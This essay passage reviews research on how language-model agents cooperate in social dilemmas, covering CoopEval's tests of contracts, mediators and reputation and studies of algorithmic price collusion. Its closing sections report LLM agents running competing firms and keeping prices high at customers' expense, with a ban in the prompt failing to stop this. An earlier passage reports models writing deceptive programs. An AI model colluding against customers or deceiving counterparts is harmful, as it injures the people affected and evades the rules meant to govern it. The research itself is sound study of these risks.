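Real agents rarely see each other's full code, but they may know something about it, such as which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues extend the theory to partial knowledge. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium, and selection for higher payoffs also led to more cooperation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote the programs. Some were cooperative and others were deceptive, so programs can be deceptive even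 when their opponents can read their code.

CliqueBot resembles a player in an older argument by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He held that fully rational players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma should cooperate because they will reach the same answer, and so will get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. In a weaker version, players need only think it likely that the other will choose as they do. If that probability is *s*, cooperating yields 3*s* and defecting yields 5 − 4*s*, so a player who reasons this way cooperates when *s* is above 5/7. Most decision theorists reject this reasoning, as they do in Hi-Lo, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) avoids part of this dispute by considering the people who design the players. If a designer can build an agent that cooperates only with agents similar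 to itself, the design does affect what the other agent does. Without a way to detect similarity, better reasoning alone wouldn't make a selfish player cooperate.

### Testing the mechanisms on language models

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each support full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that, for repetition and reputation, another round is likely enough. They then tested whether language models reach full cooperation. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Every combination of models played every game three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. The researchers left the games' names out of the prompts and instructed each model to maximise its own points.

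The four dilemmas were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which both players choose at once, and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both get that amount. If they differ, the player with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Two players who both say 5 get 5 each, but either could get 6 by saying 4. The same temptation exists at 4 and 3, so careful reasoners end up at 2.

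In the repeated games, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and players could see the last three rounds. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed one, all the models voted, and the players then decided whether to use the winning proposal. The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

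| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| **Reputation, with partners' partners** | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| **Repetition with the same partner** | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| **Mediator** | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| **Contract** | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

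Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, by far the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The other models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Unlike Li and Shirado's models, these models had an explicit goal, and defecting was the correct way to pursue it. They mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, both when they defected and when a mechanism led them to cooperate.

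Contracts and mediators worked best on average, though repetition did better than either in the trust game. Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. Ann's problem with Bob and Carol suggests that knowing more about other people's partners should have helped, but the models did slightly worse with that information. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

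These players don't seem to have weighed the future value of a good reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma with only the partner's record, the score fell from 54 to 41 to 32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 80 to 90 per cent, whereas the theory predicts that it should rise. With a fixed partner, changing that chance made little difference.

Reputation worked much better in a stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues added for comparison. Players averaged 3.7 points out of a possible 5 without a mechanism and nearly 5 with either kind of reputation. A partner's record in that game only has to show what the partner is likely to do, whereas players in the dilemmas also had to give up points to maintain a good record themselves.

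When there was a mediator, the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, limited cooperation because they often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. GPT-4o sometimes recognised its best action but chose an action at random to "stay unpredictable". Better reasoning in these two models would probably have increased cooperation. Switching on Gemini's reasoning, however, made little difference. Under repetition, its average score was 63 with reasoning and 65 without. With mediators, it was 87 with reasoning and 85 without.

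### What happens under selection

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept moving to whichever models earned the most points. All six models began with equal shares of the population, and the shares of the more successful models grew over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the average payoff fell from 7 to 2 because defectors displaced the few cooperators. With repetition, the average rose from 59 to 99, and with mediators or contracts it rose to 100. They didn't run this simulation for the reputation systems.

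Pressure to earn higher payoffs reduced cooperation in the plain games and increased it when cooperating could raise an agent's own payoff. That is good evidence against the idea that competition among selfish agents always destroys cooperation. But selection in the simulation was limited to six existing models, none of them built to exploit the others. Nachbar traced the cooperation in Axelrod's simulations to a similar restriction, though in games with a known end. A test with models trained to exploit each mechanism would be much more convincing.

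### Who enforces the rules, and which rules?

Repetition needs no outside help, but the other mechanisms need someone to keep honest records, run the mediator exactly as published, or penalize defectors. All the players would benefit from a court or a registry, but each would rather the others paid for it, so funding it is another social dilemma.

A contract also deters defection only if defectors are caught often enough. In the contract above, a lone defector who is always caught gets 2. If the defector is caught only with probability *d*, the expected payoff against a cooperator is 5 − 3*d*, which exceeds 3 whenever *d* is below two-thirds. An agent that could hide half of its defections would therefore gain on average by breaking the contract. Doubling the payment to 6 would deter it again, but only if the agent could pay and the court rarely punished the innocent. More capable agents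 could become better at monitoring as well as cheating, so greater ability might raise or lower *d*.

Players must also choose among mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues note that under each of the four, it remains an equilibrium for everyone to defect and nobody to accept the contract. Many contracts would lead to cooperation but divide the gains differently. Tewolde and colleagues held a vote because a long list of similar proposals would have left the players with a severe coordination problem of the kind found in Hi-Lo, but the vote could solve that problem only if someone imposed it.

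Contracts can divide payoffs very unevenly. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Full cooperation without payments would have given each 1.5. Claude's results varied a lot between runs, but they show that a contract can produce cooperation and still leave one side worse off than it would be with no agreement. A careful reasoner should reject such a contract, but it might then hold out for better terms and end up with no agreement.

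### Assurance without trust

Someone who delegates to the mediator above can't lose by it, so delegating hardly counts as trust. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Toshio and Midori Yamagishi, 1994) draws a distinction that applies here, between assurance and trust. People have assurance when they expect a partner to cooperate because the partner's incentives require it. They have trust when they think well of a partner despite incomplete information about that partner. A contract provides assurance, and so does a long relationship that both sides depend on.

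The Yamagishis argued that people often respond to uncertainty by forming committed relationships, but that these become a liability when there are better opportunities elsewhere. Suppose a shopkeeper earns 3 a week from a supplier who has every reason to be reliable. A new supplier would bring in 5 if honest and nothing if not. The shopkeeper should switch only if the new supplier is more than 60 per cent likely to be honest. A shopkeeper who generally trusts people will take the offer, while one who relies on assurance alone will stay with the current supplier even if most suppliers are honest.

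In *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe tested the theory in both countries. As it predicts, people formed more committed relationships when they were uncertain about others, and those with high general trust formed fewer. In related experiments, people with high trust were also more sensitive to signs of untrustworthiness and better at predicting what others would do in a prisoner's dilemma. High trust therefore needn't come from failing to think about other people's motives.

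If capable agents rely on contracts for everything, they may cooperate more while trusting each other less. That would be a small loss where contracts are easy to write and enforce. But nobody can specify in advance everything a builder, a doctor or a colleague ought to do, and a purely selfish partner has no reason to be considerate in situations the contract doesn't cover. The mechanisms in *CoopEval* get selfish agents to behave well in games with two to four clearly described actions, but they don't make the agents more trustworthy in situations that nobody has described.

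### Cooperation against outsiders

Firms that keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. Each could gain for a while by undercutting the others, but that might start a price war, so the folk theorem applies to them as well. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in charge of competing firms for 300 periods. They instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The copies couldn't communicate, but they saw each other's past prices.

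If each firm played its best reply in a single period, both would charge 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. The copies charged about 1.69 on average with a prompt that mentioned undercutting, and substantially more with a prompt that only stressed profit. They also tended to follow each other's price cuts and increases. To test whether concern about price wars kept prices high, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set higher prices than it had originally.

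Greater ability hasn't ended this behaviour. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 on a high reasoning setting and the profit prompt, and it charged 1.79 on average. They also cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which human managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices up, while those with lower skills undercut competitors more and earned less. The abler students at Warwick sustained cooperation in much the same way, but their experiment had no customers who paid higher prices as a result.

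Differences between agents might break up collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of language models colluded readily, but that a language model couldn't collude with a simpler algorithm that learned by trial and error and missed its signals. Mixing different language models breaks up collusion less reliably. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four firms, using small models from four companies with reasoning off or at a minimum. When all four firms used the same model, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from acting as a monopoly with Claude, 72 per cent with Gemini, 24 per cent with DeepSeek and none with GPT. Mixed markets were on average about as collusive as uniform ones, though the market with one model from each company was less collusive.

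Telling the agents not to collude may not help either. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared a ban in the prompt with public rules and outside enforcement, in markets where language models decided how much to produce. According to Lee, the enforcement reduced collusion and the ban alone did not. The customers in these markets therefore needed an outside enforcer to stop the firms from cooperating, the same kind of enforcer that players in a social dilemma need to keep them cooperating.
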